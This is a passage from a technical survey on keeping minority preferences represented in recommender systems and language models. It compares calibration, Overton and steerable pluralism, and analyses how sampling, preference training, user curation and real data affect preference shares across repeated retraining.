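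Steck suggests using either equal shares for all genres or the average of all users' shares as the prior. The average adds little for unpopular genres. If documentaries make up 2% of everyone's viewing, their target for this user rises from zero to only 0.4%, or one place in 250. Equal shares give them more, but MovieLens has 19 genres, so each genre new to the user would get only about half a place on a list of fifty.

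Steck recommends the prior for practical use but left it out of the experiments. In *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, Kaya and Bridge (2019) later tested a prior set to the average of all users' shares. It made the lists slightly more diverse but less precise and worse calibrated, and they judged that it could not compete with plain calibration. Part of that loss comes from the test, because the precision and calibration measures both reward similarity to the user's history. Only a test with live users could show whether the prior helps people find new interests.

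Corrêa da Silva and Jannach add that calibration can make lists less diverse for people with a single interest. Suppose a recommender offers eight romances and two comedies to someone who has watched only romances. The comedies produce a miscalibration of about 0.22, so re-ranking would tend to replace them with more romances. Calibration is harder for new users, because three watched romances reveal little about a person's tastes. On a recruitment site, matching a company's past choices of candidates could also preserve a gender bias.

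For people with several interests, however, the usual alternative of ranking by accuracy is even narrower. It gave the 70/30 user ten romances. In Kaya and Bridge's experiments, calibrating by genre made both film and music lists more varied in genre. The objection therefore supports adding some exploration to calibration, but not going back to ranking by score alone.

### An assistant gives one answer at a time

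A user who reads only one answer can't benefit from a mix. Suppose 70% of users want short answers, 30% want detailed ones, and each user is satisfied only by the style they want.

| Policy | Short-answer users who get their style | Detailed-answer users who get theirs | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's style | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Sample in proportion | 70% | 30% | 58% |
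| Know each user's preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Proportional sampling fails most of the minority on any given request, and it fails 30% of the majority, who were all satisfied before. It also treats the groups unequally, because each group's success rate equals its share of users. A group with 5% of the users gets its preferred answer only 5% of the time. Choosing the style by coin toss would treat the groups equally, but it would satisfy only half of each.

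Even with imperfect knowledge of the user, a system can do better than proportional sampling. If it guesses correctly for 95% of the majority and 40% of the minority, 78.5% of all users get the style they want, and the minority also does better than under proportional sampling. But 60% of the minority still get the wrong style, which isn't apparent from the overall figure.

Sampling is easier to defend when the system has no information about the user. With sampling, someone who wants detailed answers has only about a 3% chance of getting ten short ones in a row (0.7¹⁰), whereas under majority choice they would never see a detailed one. After seeing a detailed answer, they can ask for more. Sampling also helps developers learn who would like detailed answers, which they can't do if the assistant gives only short ones, because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, people can't select a view that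 never appears among the options.

Yet gathering evidence doesn't require exact proportions. Spotify's system picked a mix partly at random in only 1.5% of cases. Randomness can also be a drawback. Sorensen and colleagues give customer support as a setting where developers may not want it, and two customers who ask about the same refund should get the same answer.

The critics are largely right on this point. If an assistant can find out what a user wants with reasonable effort and without intruding, doing so serves minorities better than sampling in proportion.

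### Proportion repeats harmful and false opinions

Suppose 20% of a population believes that antibiotics cure colds. A model that matched the population would tell one user in five that they do, or 200,000 people out of every million who ask. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers, then matching the shares within it:

P(answer) = share of people who give it / total share of all answers in the window

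If opinion splits 60/30/10 and the 10% answer lies outside the window, the model gives the other two about 67% and 33% of the time.

Deciding what belongs in the window is harder. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They let developers add restrictions, such as safety rules. Without such restrictions, the second criterion would let in a widespread falsehood. They also suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support. But a 5% threshold would admit the belief about antibiotics while excluding a harmless taste that 3% of people share.

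An assistant should therefore treat taste and fact differently. If 20% of people like humour in their answers, that is itself a reason to be humorous some of the time. But an assistant can report that 20% of people hold a false belief without telling anyone that it is true. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

Many questions mix evidence and values. Whether a city should expand car-free streets depends partly on evidence about what would happen to traffic and partly on how much residents value quiet streets over easy access by car. Proportion is a sensible goal only for the part about values.

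Any boundary carries risks for minorities. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that limits on acceptable perspectives may silence marginalised views. Basing the boundary on evidence and harm instead of popularity would reduce that risk, although people also disagree about what is harmful. This objection matters little for tastes such as length and tone, because developers would rarely need to exclude any of them.

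### A matching total can hide mismatched groups

Errors can cancel out across groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the shares of two groups with opposite 80/20 splits. The total is right, but 60% of the probability is misplaced within each group. A model that gave everyone a 50/50 mix would also match the total, with 30% misplaced within each group.

Even a small error within one group can remove a minority's answer. Suppose the members of a group choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking for missing answers separately from measuring the overall distance between the two distributions.

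The natural reply is to match proportions within each group. If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, the population's shares are a weighted average:

P(answer) = Σ (group's share of the population) · P(answer | group)

A model that is right for every group and weights the groups correctly will also be right overall, while the reverse doesn't hold.

Getting enough data is difficult. If a survey of 1,000 people covers five age bands and four regions, each combination of age and region has about 50 respondents. When 10% of such a group holds a view, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the survey's estimate could easily be 6% or 14%. A model trained on such estimates may learn nonexistent differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani suggest testing the model on questions where the groups are known to agree.

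Matching by group also helps individual users, but to a limited extent. In the group that splits 80/20, sampling answers in the group's own proportions gives 68% of members the answer they prefer, compared with 50% under the uniform mix. Smaller groups with more similar members would raise that figure. With groups of one, the system would give each person the answer they prefer and would no longer need to match proportions.

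### Covering interests without fixing their shares

Recommender researchers have an alternative to proportion that keeps lesser interests on the list. Intent-aware recommendation tries to include something suitable for each of a person's interests. The idea comes from search engines, which can't tell whether someone who types "jaguar" wants the animal or the car and so show results for both. One common version selects the list that maximises

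Σ p(a|u) · [1 − Π (1 − p(i|u,a))]

Here p(a|u) is the weight of interest a in the user's history, and p(i|u,a) is the chance that the user would choose item i when following that interest. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one item on the list suits the interest. Each good item makes the next one of the same kind less valuable.

Kaya and Bridge illustrate the difference with a listener whose history is 70% jazz and 30% rock. A calibrated list of ten has seven jazz songs and three rock songs. With the formula above, the split depends on how likely the listener is to enjoy each song. The table shows the splits that greedy selection produces for three sets of invented probabilities.

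| Chance that a jazz song suits | Chance that a rock song suits | List of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6 jazz, 4 rock |
| 10% | 10% | 9 jazz, 1 rock |
| 90% | 20% | 2 jazz, 8 rock |

In the last row, two jazz songs almost guarantee that the listener finds one they like, so the remaining places go to rock. Coverage can therefore give a lesser interest far more than its share, or far less when the listener is unlikely to like any given song.

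Kaya and Bridge compared the two approaches on MovieLens 20 Million and on Taste Profile, a collection of listening records from about 376,000 people. Each method re-ranked 100 candidates from a matrix factorisation model into a list of ten. They defined interests in two ways, by genre and by subprofiles, which are groups of items in a person's history that tend to appeal to the same users. As in Steck's method, λ sets the weight given to calibration or coverage.

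| Method | Interests defined by | Precision on films, compared with the original lists | Precision on music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Genre | Lower at many settings, with the sharpest fall as λ rose | Smaller losses than on films |
| Intent-aware | Genre | Lower at many settings | Smaller losses than on films |
| Calibrated | Subprofile | No loss until λ reached 0.7 | Higher at every setting |
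| Intent-aware | Subprofile | No loss until λ reached 0.8 | Higher at every setting |

Intent-aware recommendation with subprofiles gave the best combination of precision and diversity, followed by calibration with subprofiles. All four methods also brought the genre mix of the film lists closer to users' histories, although two did not use genre labels.

How interests were defined affected precision more than whether the recommendations aimed for coverage or proportion. Kaya and Bridge note that genre labels are often inconsistent and may not describe subjective tastes. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against matching genres than against matching proportions. This test was also single-round and offline, and they left trials with users to future work.

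### Overton and steerable pluralism as alternatives

For an assistant, the closest equivalent to coverage is Overton pluralism, which puts all the reasonable views into one answer. Under steerable pluralism, the user chooses the view, or the assistant chooses it based on something it knows about the user.

| Goal | What a minority user gets | Evidence it needs | How it could drift under retraining |
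|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | Their preferred answer as often as their group's share | How common each preference is in a chosen population | Small shares shrink |
| Overton pluralism | Their view in every answer, alongside others | Which views people hold or consider defensible | Answers become more one-sided |
| Steerable pluralism | Their preferred answer when they ask for it | What people with that perspective actually prefer | The default follows the majority, and personal profiles narrow |

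Some evidence suggests that ordinary training already pushes assistants towards Overton pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to versions of Meta's Llama 2, sampling five answers to each. The base model, which had no preference training, mostly took one side. The chat version presented both sides far more often, in answers about eleven times as long. Its answers varied less between attempts, but each contained more. Lake and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing unhelpful content and combining information. This qualifies the evidence for preference collapse, much of which comes from survey questions where the model must pick one option.

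An answer that gives both sides can still leave out many views. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 people in the United States. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is full coverage. The benchmark sorts people into clusters by opinion. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated version in which a judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well an answer represents each person, then averages the ratings within each cluster. Bland answers don't automatically score well, since politically neutral models tended to have somewhat lower coverage, according to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026).

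A model could score well on coverage alone by inventing views, so Wu and Bodhwani also measure validity, the share of the model's views that people support. If people hold five views and the model presents three of them plus one it invented, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%.

Overton pluralism has limits as a substitute for proportion. An answer can present three opinions on car-free streets, but it can't satisfy both people who want a short answer and people who want a long one. Overton pluralism can also create false balance by giving a view held by 3% of people as much space as one held by 97%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, which brings proportions back as information in the answer.

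Retraining could also narrow the range of views a model presents. Sorensen and colleagues note that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so feedback may favour a confident answer over one that presents several views. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own belief. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them and developers train on those ratings, the next version could cover even fewer views. This is plausible, but the study didn't follow models through retraining.

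Steerable pluralism offers a minority user the most, since a faithful model can give them what they want every time. But they have to know that they can ask, while majority users get what they want by default. The model must also represent the requested perspective accurately. Suppose 60% of a group prefers detailed answers. The default model gives detailed answers 50% of the time, and the model steered towards that group gives them 95% of the time. Steering moves the model in the right direction but greatly exaggerates the group's mild preference, increasing the error from 10 to 35 percentage points.

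The filter-bubble objection also applies to personalised models, which Ziems and colleagues warn could become echo chambers that reinforce users' beliefs. They also describe a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A model that learns from this behaviour would supply them, although hints might better serve the student's goal of learning. If few users ask for a particular perspective, developers will also have little feedback on how well the model handles it, and its responses from that perspective could get worse unnoticed as developers improve the default.

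Research on the alternatives is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by goal and by whose preferences they used as the standard, counting a paper once for each combination it covered. Of the 38 entries, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only four Overton pluralism. None of those four measured coverage separately for countries or social groups, so it is largely unknown whether an answer that seems complete to a whole population also seems complete to its minorities.

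### Where proportion remains the natural goal

Proportion works best when one person sees many outputs together. On a recommendation list, a viewer can easily skip an unwanted action film, and a household that shares an account can find something for everyone. Proportion also suits a writer who asks an assistant for twenty story ideas. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that distributional pluralism may help in creative work.

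Proportion is also the right goal when the output has to describe a population. Sorensen and colleagues mention simulating groups of people and trying out surveys before running them. A researcher who tests a questionnaire on 1,000 simulated respondents needs about 300 of them to hold a view that 30% of people hold. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be useless for this, and so would one that gave 1,000 balanced summaries.

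When an assistant can give only one answer on a matter of taste, proportion is a reasonable fallback if it knows nothing about the user and a mismatch does little harm. If a parent asks for a bedtime story without giving details, the assistant can choose between dragons and detectives in proportion to their popularity. If the parent mentions that the child loves detectives, the assistant should write about a detective.

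## Does the system sample from preferences or optimise for the favourite?

A proportion worth having at launch may not survive retraining, depending largely on how the system turns what it has learned into outputs. If 70% of past choices favour one option, the system can sample, giving that option 70% of the time, or optimise for the favourite, giving it every time. When those outputs enter the next round's data, sampling roughly reproduces the learned shares, while optimising enlarges the majority. Arguments that proportions will last assume something close to sampling, while predictions of collapse mostly assume optimisation.

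### Nurses, doctors and a growing dataset

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose outputs end up on the internet, where developers collect them to train the next version. They cite Steck's calibrated recommendation as a possible remedy for recommenders that crowd out minorities, and their own argument also relies on matching shares.

Their example is a model that tags photos, some of which show female healthcare workers with nothing to indicate whether they are nurses or doctors. The training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors, so the most accurate model tags every such photo "nurse", just as the most accurate list in Steck's example contains only romances.

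Suppose the dataset starts with 300 of these photos, and users add 300 more each round, tagged by the model. If the model always chooses "nurse", the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83% after one round and 89% after two. If it samples, the share stays at 67% on average.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the models it produces have nearly the same shares in their outputs as in their training data:

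|average share in the training data − average share in the model's outputs| ≤ δ

The share can be of any chosen property, such as the tag "nurse", and δ is the largest error allowed. The condition has to hold for any mix of tags on the same kinds of photo, because the mix changes in later rounds as the model's own tags enter the data.

Sampling from a model that has learned the probabilities to within δ meets the condition, but always choosing its most probable answer may not. Classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly may be an exception, through what is called distributional generalisation. Such a classifier has learned the individual tags of many near-identical photos, some "nurse" and some "doctor", and it tends to repeat that mixture across new photos even though it always picks its top answer. This conjecture has experimental support, but nobody had shown that it holds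 for language models when Taori and Hashimoto wrote.

Calibrated re-ranking is a third possibility. It matches shares without randomness, but it has to round them to whole places. On a list of ten, an interest with a 3% share can get either one place or none. Steck's measure of miscalibration is 0.036 if the interest gets one place and 0.109 if it gets none, so a strongly calibrated list gives it one place, which is 10% of the list. A weakly calibrated list may never show it. Either way, the error goes in the same direction every time, whereas random draws would give the interest at least one place on about one list in four and average 3% of places over many lists.

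### How large the error can become

In the setting that Taori and Hashimoto analyse, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, and all earlier data stay in the dataset. They prove that the model's average error never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m

The formula describes a balance. Suppose the dataset's share is off by d. The model adds at most δ, so its outputs are off by at most d + δ. The new examples from people have no error and dilute it. The error stops growing when the new data are exactly as wrong as the old:

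d = k/(m + k) · (d + δ)

Solving this for d + δ gives the bound. If δ is 0.02 and people label half of the new examples, the model's shares can be off by at most four percentage points. If people label only one new example in ten, the shares can be off by up to 20 points, so a taste with a 30% share could fall to 10% or rise to 50%.

The limit is the same number of percentage points for every taste, so it protects small ones least. A four-point error would be minor for a taste with a 30% share but could eliminate one with a 3% share. If people label nothing, there is no limit unless δ is exactly zero.

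The theorem assumes that people's labels keep following the original distribution, uninfluenced by the model, and that the mix of inputs doesn't change. These assumptions are plausible for photo tags but stronger for an assistant, because users can change both what they ask and what they like. The theorem also assumes that calibration doesn't get worse as the dataset grows.

### The experiments of 2022

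The first experiment used artificial images of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. Taori and Hashimoto started with 50,000 images, added 5,000 per round and retrained a classifier from scratch each time. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. This fits the conjecture that classifiers can behave like samplers even when, as here, they always choose their top label. The classifier's accuracy improved by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second.

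Part of this stability came from the growing dataset. When Taori and Hashimoto trained on only 50,000 randomly chosen images each round, the dog share rose further and came closer to the theoretical limit.

The other two experiments were less reassuring. The first tracked activities for which 60–80% of the human labels were female, using a model that identifies the activity in a photo and labels the people and objects involved. In the second, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences from a collection chosen for varying levels of toxicity. It used either nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the most probable ones, or beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the most probable. In every row of the table, the model supplied 80% of the new examples.

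| Task and method | What was tracked | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling people, 16 rounds | Female labels | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Text by nucleus sampling, 13 rounds | Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Text by beam search, 13 rounds | Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Text by nucleus sampling, 13 rounds | Quotation marks per completion | Not given | 0.4 | 0.6 |
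| Text by beam search, 13 rounds | Quotation marks per completion | Not given | 2.5 | 5.7 |

In the labelling task, most of the distortion was present before any feedback. The first model raised the share of female labels from 70% to 90%, and 16 rounds of retraining added seven points (five when people labelled half of the new photos). Because the initial error was 20 points, even the more favourable bound allows 110% female labels, so it rules nothing out. Activities that started with mostly male labels became more male, so the minority label lost share whether it was male or female.

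Beam search and nucleus sampling gave clearly different results on text. Quotation marks, a simple sign of repetitive text, more than doubled under beam search, exceeding the theoretical limit. But a stable share need not be proportional. Under nucleus sampling, the toxic share stayed at 14.5% throughout, compared with 23% in the human text. If toxicity had been a harmless minority taste, the system would have underrepresented it by more than a third in every round without any visible drift.

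Taori and Hashimoto also tried to make beam search behave like a sampler by training GPT-2 for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. The final model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7. But perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so the result is more useful as evidence for the theory than as a practical remedy.

### Newer models and the details of sampling

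*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers have largely stopped using beam search for conversation and creative writing. Current systems sample instead, but usually with adjustments that favour probable words, and the effects can add up over many rounds.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos compared the methods over nine rounds with GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2. In each round, they had the latest model write the second half of Wikipedia passages from the first half, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations. The table shows perplexity on human text, where lower is better, and a variety score, which is higher when the generated text repeats itself less. Human text has a variety score of 89.

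| Method | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 variety | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29 → 78 | 17 → 11 | 13 → 89 | 7 → 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 88 → 25 | 13 → 24 | 83 → 24 |
| Nucleus sampling | 29 → 49 | 92 → 87 | 13 → 22 | 87 → 47 |
| Pure sampling | 29 → 59 | 95 → 100 | 13 → 15 | 91 → 92 |

For SmolLM2, pure sampling preserved both quality and variety far better than any other method. For GPT-2, it preserved variety but not quality, and by the ninth round the text was little like human writing. This is likely because GPT-2 gives too much probability to unnatural continuations, which pure sampling then copies into the next dataset. So sampling preserves people's shares only if the model has learned them correctly.

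The row for a temperature of 0.9 is the most surprising, because that setting is close to pure sampling (a temperature of 1) and looks harmless in the first round. A calculation suggests why it does so much damage. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose a model chooses between two answers in a single step, learns its training data perfectly, and trains only on its own outputs. At T = 0.9, an answer with a 10% share falls to 8.0% after one round and 0.3% after nine.

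Excluding improbable words can remove a minority taste in one step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, usually between 90% and 95%. If the first word of a reply determines its style, and three styles have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, a threshold of 90% keeps the first two and drops the third.

A third study found growing bias in a model that sampled throughout. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 professional biographies and then on biographies it had partly written itself. To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. They then compared how often it was right for men and for women.

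The score for this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds when each model continued from the last, and to 17.9 when each round started afresh. The model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors. The gap had already grown after one round, when the model's general knowledge had barely declined.

These results are a warning, but they don't show that exact sampling fails, because the model sampled at a temperature of 0.9 rather than 1 and no new human biographies entered the data. The trend was also uneven. With another way of generating the biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back at 13.5 by the fifth, although by then the model did no better than guessing on a knowledge test. Proskurina and colleagues also measured how well the model recognises professions, not the share of each gender in its outputs.

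An assistant that draws words at random reproduces the model's own probabilities, which preference training may already have concentrated on one answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes research in which models trained to follow instructions gave almost the same answer each time they were asked for a random draw. The problem grew with every stage of training after the first, although the same models could state the correct distribution. According to *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), frontier models still fail to sample directly from a target distribution, though they can do it if given random numbers. Both papers treat this failure as one that training can reduce. The shares that an assistant passes to the next round therefore depend at least as much on its training objective as on its temperature.

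### Repeating preference training

The one-round formula from Slocum and colleagues can be extended to many rounds. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of one answer divided by that of the other, so a 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. One round of standard training multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If each new model then becomes the next reference model, the multiplication repeats:

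odds after t rounds = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(t/β)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. With an evenly split starting model and β = 1, the setting that reproduces the raters' split in a single round, the majority's answer appears this often:

| Raters who prefer it | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
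| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

This is an illustration, not an experimental result. It assumes that training reaches its optimum, that raters split the same way every time, and that developers keep collecting comparisons of the two answers. The majority's answer still takes over, even though nobody's tastes change and the reward model is correct in every round, because the reference model already reflects the earlier votes and each round counts them again.

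Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. Developers typically use a β of 0.1 or less, so a 60% majority takes over in the first round and later rounds change little. If the reference model is updated every round, a large β only delays this. Starting with a model that favours the minority also only delays it. At β = 1, if the starting model gives the minority's answer 90% of the time, the 60% majority's answer still overtakes the minority's in the sixth round.

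The third assumption would probably fail before the tenth round. If developers compare pairs of answers drawn from the current model, 48% of pairs contain both answers when the model is split 60/40, but only about 4% do when it is split 98/2. The reward model would have little evidence about the minority's answer. This could slow the majority answer's rise or make it erratic, but it would also make the minority's lost share harder to restore.

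One remedy is to use the same reference model in every round. With an evenly split reference and β = 1, each round gives 60% again. Preference matching, the method from Xiao and colleagues, has a target that depends only on the reward model's scores, not on the reference model. In theory, even a model that had drifted to 98% would return to 60% in one round, provided the reward model still reflected the raters' preferences.

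In practice the separation is incomplete, because Xiao and colleagues still needed the reference model to rule out unnatural text. If the reference model is updated each round and a minority's answer becomes rare enough, the method could start ruling out that answer as unnatural too. They tested only one round, so it is unclear how soon this would happen.

Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy a weight α separate from the reference model's weight β, lies in between. Repeating its formula with a moving reference gives

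log-odds after the next round = (β/α) · current log-odds + (1/α) · raters' log-odds

When α is larger than β, the influence of earlier rounds fades and the log-odds settle at the raters' log-odds divided by α − β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a 60/40 split settles at 61/39, which is nearly proportional. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, it settles at 98/2, so a modest increase in diversity prevents complete collapse but leaves the minority very little. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) finds that, in a related theoretical setting, retraining can settle on a mixture if developers apply two reward functions in fixed proportions.

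### A test with a moving starting point

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on recent models in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, and repeatedly trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. In the version with direct preference optimisation, they treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected in each cycle.

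When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and also used it as the reference, optimism and a mystical tone grew stronger across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The responses mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became very short. When each cycle started from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained in one configuration, where it stopped after the second cycle.

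This result agrees with the formula that a moving reference is dangerous. But it doesn't test a divided population, because the latest model won every comparison, as if all the raters agreed. Restarting resets both the weights and the reference model, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A direct test would keep the raters split 60/40 and change only the reference.

By contrast, when models simply imitated the previous model's outputs, traits mostly stayed constant or faded. When they imitated documents instead of chat responses, only 12 of 270 trials showed clear growth. Roe and colleagues consider this good for safety because harmful traits are unlikely to build up by accident. It is less reassuring for minority tastes, because when a trait that reflects such a taste fades, the system stops serving that taste.

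### Chance losses under exact sampling

Even a perfect sampler can lose a taste by bad luck. If 1% of outputs reflect a taste and the next training set contains 100 outputs, the chance that none of them reflects it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on a set with none would have no examples of the taste to learn from.

In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed what happens when each model is trained on the previous model's samples. In their simplest case, there are two options, each model learns the exact shares in its data, and its samples entirely replace those data in the next round. A share of 30% might become 33%, then 29%, then 36%. Nothing pulls it back towards 30%, and once it reaches zero or 100% it can never change. They prove that one option always takes over eventually. An option that starts at 30% has a 30%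 chance of taking over and a 70% chance of vanishing.

Population geneticists call this process genetic drift, and *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies their standard model of it to image generators.

Averaged over many runs, the option keeps its 30% share, so the training method is consistently calibrated with δ = 0. But every run ends with one option gone. Taori and Hashimoto's theorem limits the average error over many possible runs, while a company's users experience only one.

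How fast this happens depends on the number of samples. The table shows the minimum chance that a taste starting at 1% survives at all, calculated from the lower bound by Suresh and colleagues.

| Samples per round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |

With more samples each round, the losses can stay small indefinitely. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of models trained only on their predecessors' outputs. Under this limit, doubling the number of samples every round keeps the expected error below twice its initial level. Roe and colleagues saw something similar in practice when they imitated chat responses. With only a few dozen examples per cycle, two extra examples in the initial training set could make the mystical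 tone decay instead of grow, but with 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle the tone stayed fairly constant.

Keeping the old data also slows the drift. A standard model for this is the Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that the share of each colour settles at a random value that depends mostly on the first few draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between zero and one is equally likely.

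A larger starting set keeps a taste's final share closer to its initial value. Suppose the urn represents a pool of training examples, a perfect sampler adds one example at a time, and nobody removes any. If 3 of the first 10 examples reflect a taste, its final share averages 30%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If 30 of the first 100 do, the standard deviation is under five points. A taste with one example in the first 100 can't vanish from the pool, but it has about a 9% chance of ending below a tenth of its original share. Fresh data from people would change these figures by pulling the share back toward its initial value.

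When a taste is common and the dataset is large, chance shifts its share much less than optimisation does. With 10,000 samples per round and full replacement, a 60/40 split typically moves by about 1.5 percentage points over ten rounds by chance. Standard preference training with a moving reference moves it by 38 points, even at β = 1, and more data doesn't reduce that shift. Chance matters more for rare tastes in narrow areas. A company may have a million ratings but only 100 for letters of condolence. If just one of those came from someone who prefers a plain, unsentimental style, the next 100 may include nobody who does.

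## Does data from outside the loop hold the proportions in place?

Few training sets consist entirely of the previous model's outputs. Developers also add human writing, new surveys and ratings from paid panels. If the deployed system has not influenced the proportions in this data, those proportions are model-independent, and they pull a drifting share back towards its original value. The strength of this pull depends on how the model's own outputs are selected for the training set. If they are sampled at random, a small but steady supply of outside data eventually restores the right shares. But if users have picked their favourites, a minority taste usually settles below its proper share, however long the loop runs.

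### When users keep the best of several outputs

Midjourney, an image generator, makes four pictures for each request, and the user can choose one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new models on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop of this kind:

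1. The model produces K outputs.
2. A user picks one of them, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is a reward that measures how much people like that output.
3. The next model learns to imitate the picks.

When K is very large, one round changes the probability of an output x as follows:

P_new(x) = P_old(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old model's outputs)

Standard preference training does the same at β = 1 when each new model becomes the next reference model. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of picking have the same effect as a single round of RLHF with β = 1/t. The developers only copy what users kept, so nobody in this loop trains a reward model or tries to optimise anything.

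When users choose from many outputs, the answer that 60% of them prefer therefore rises from half of all outputs to 98% in ten rounds, as it does under repeated preference training. When they choose from only two, it reaches 89%, because both outputs are often the same kind of answer, so the user can't choose between kinds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that only the highest-reward outputs remain in the end. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal classes such as planes, cats and ships. When the simulated users preferred planes, planes took over within ten rounds. In a second test, selection favoured any picture that a classifier recognised with confidence, whatever its class. The class shares still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A general quality score could similarly drive out a style of answer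 that it rates slightly lower.

### Real data set a floor

Suppose a fixed fraction of every training set is real data. Whatever users pick, a taste's share in the new model can't fall below that fraction multiplied by the taste's share in the real data. If half of each training set is real, a taste with a 30% share of the real data can't fall below 15%.

The share settles somewhat above this floor, at the point where another round of the loop doesn't change it. In the table, detailed answers make up 30% of the real data, and users choosing between a detailed and a short answer pick the detailed one 30% of the time.

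| Real data in each training set | Floor | Final share, many outputs to choose from | Final share, two outputs to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 28% | 29% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Real data stop the slide but don't undo it, because the picks apply the 70/30 preference again in every round.

In another test by Ferbach and colleagues, real data made up two thirds of each training set. The class shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The paper's formal limit on how far the model can move from the real data applies only when the picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options shown for each pick. For a service that shows four pictures, that means less than a quarter.

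*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to raters who differ, and finds that mixing in reference data still leads to a fixed point. But according to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, that theory treats the differences as noise around one shared preference, so it doesn't describe a group with its own taste. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add that real data are not enough when some of the people choosing have preferences that conflict with the users'.

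### Two groups with fixed weights

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* replaces the single reward with two, one for each group. The first group's reward decides a pick with probability q, and the second group's decides it with probability 1 − q:

P_new(x) = P_old(x) · [q · e^r1(x)/Z1 + (1 − q) · e^r2(x)/Z2]

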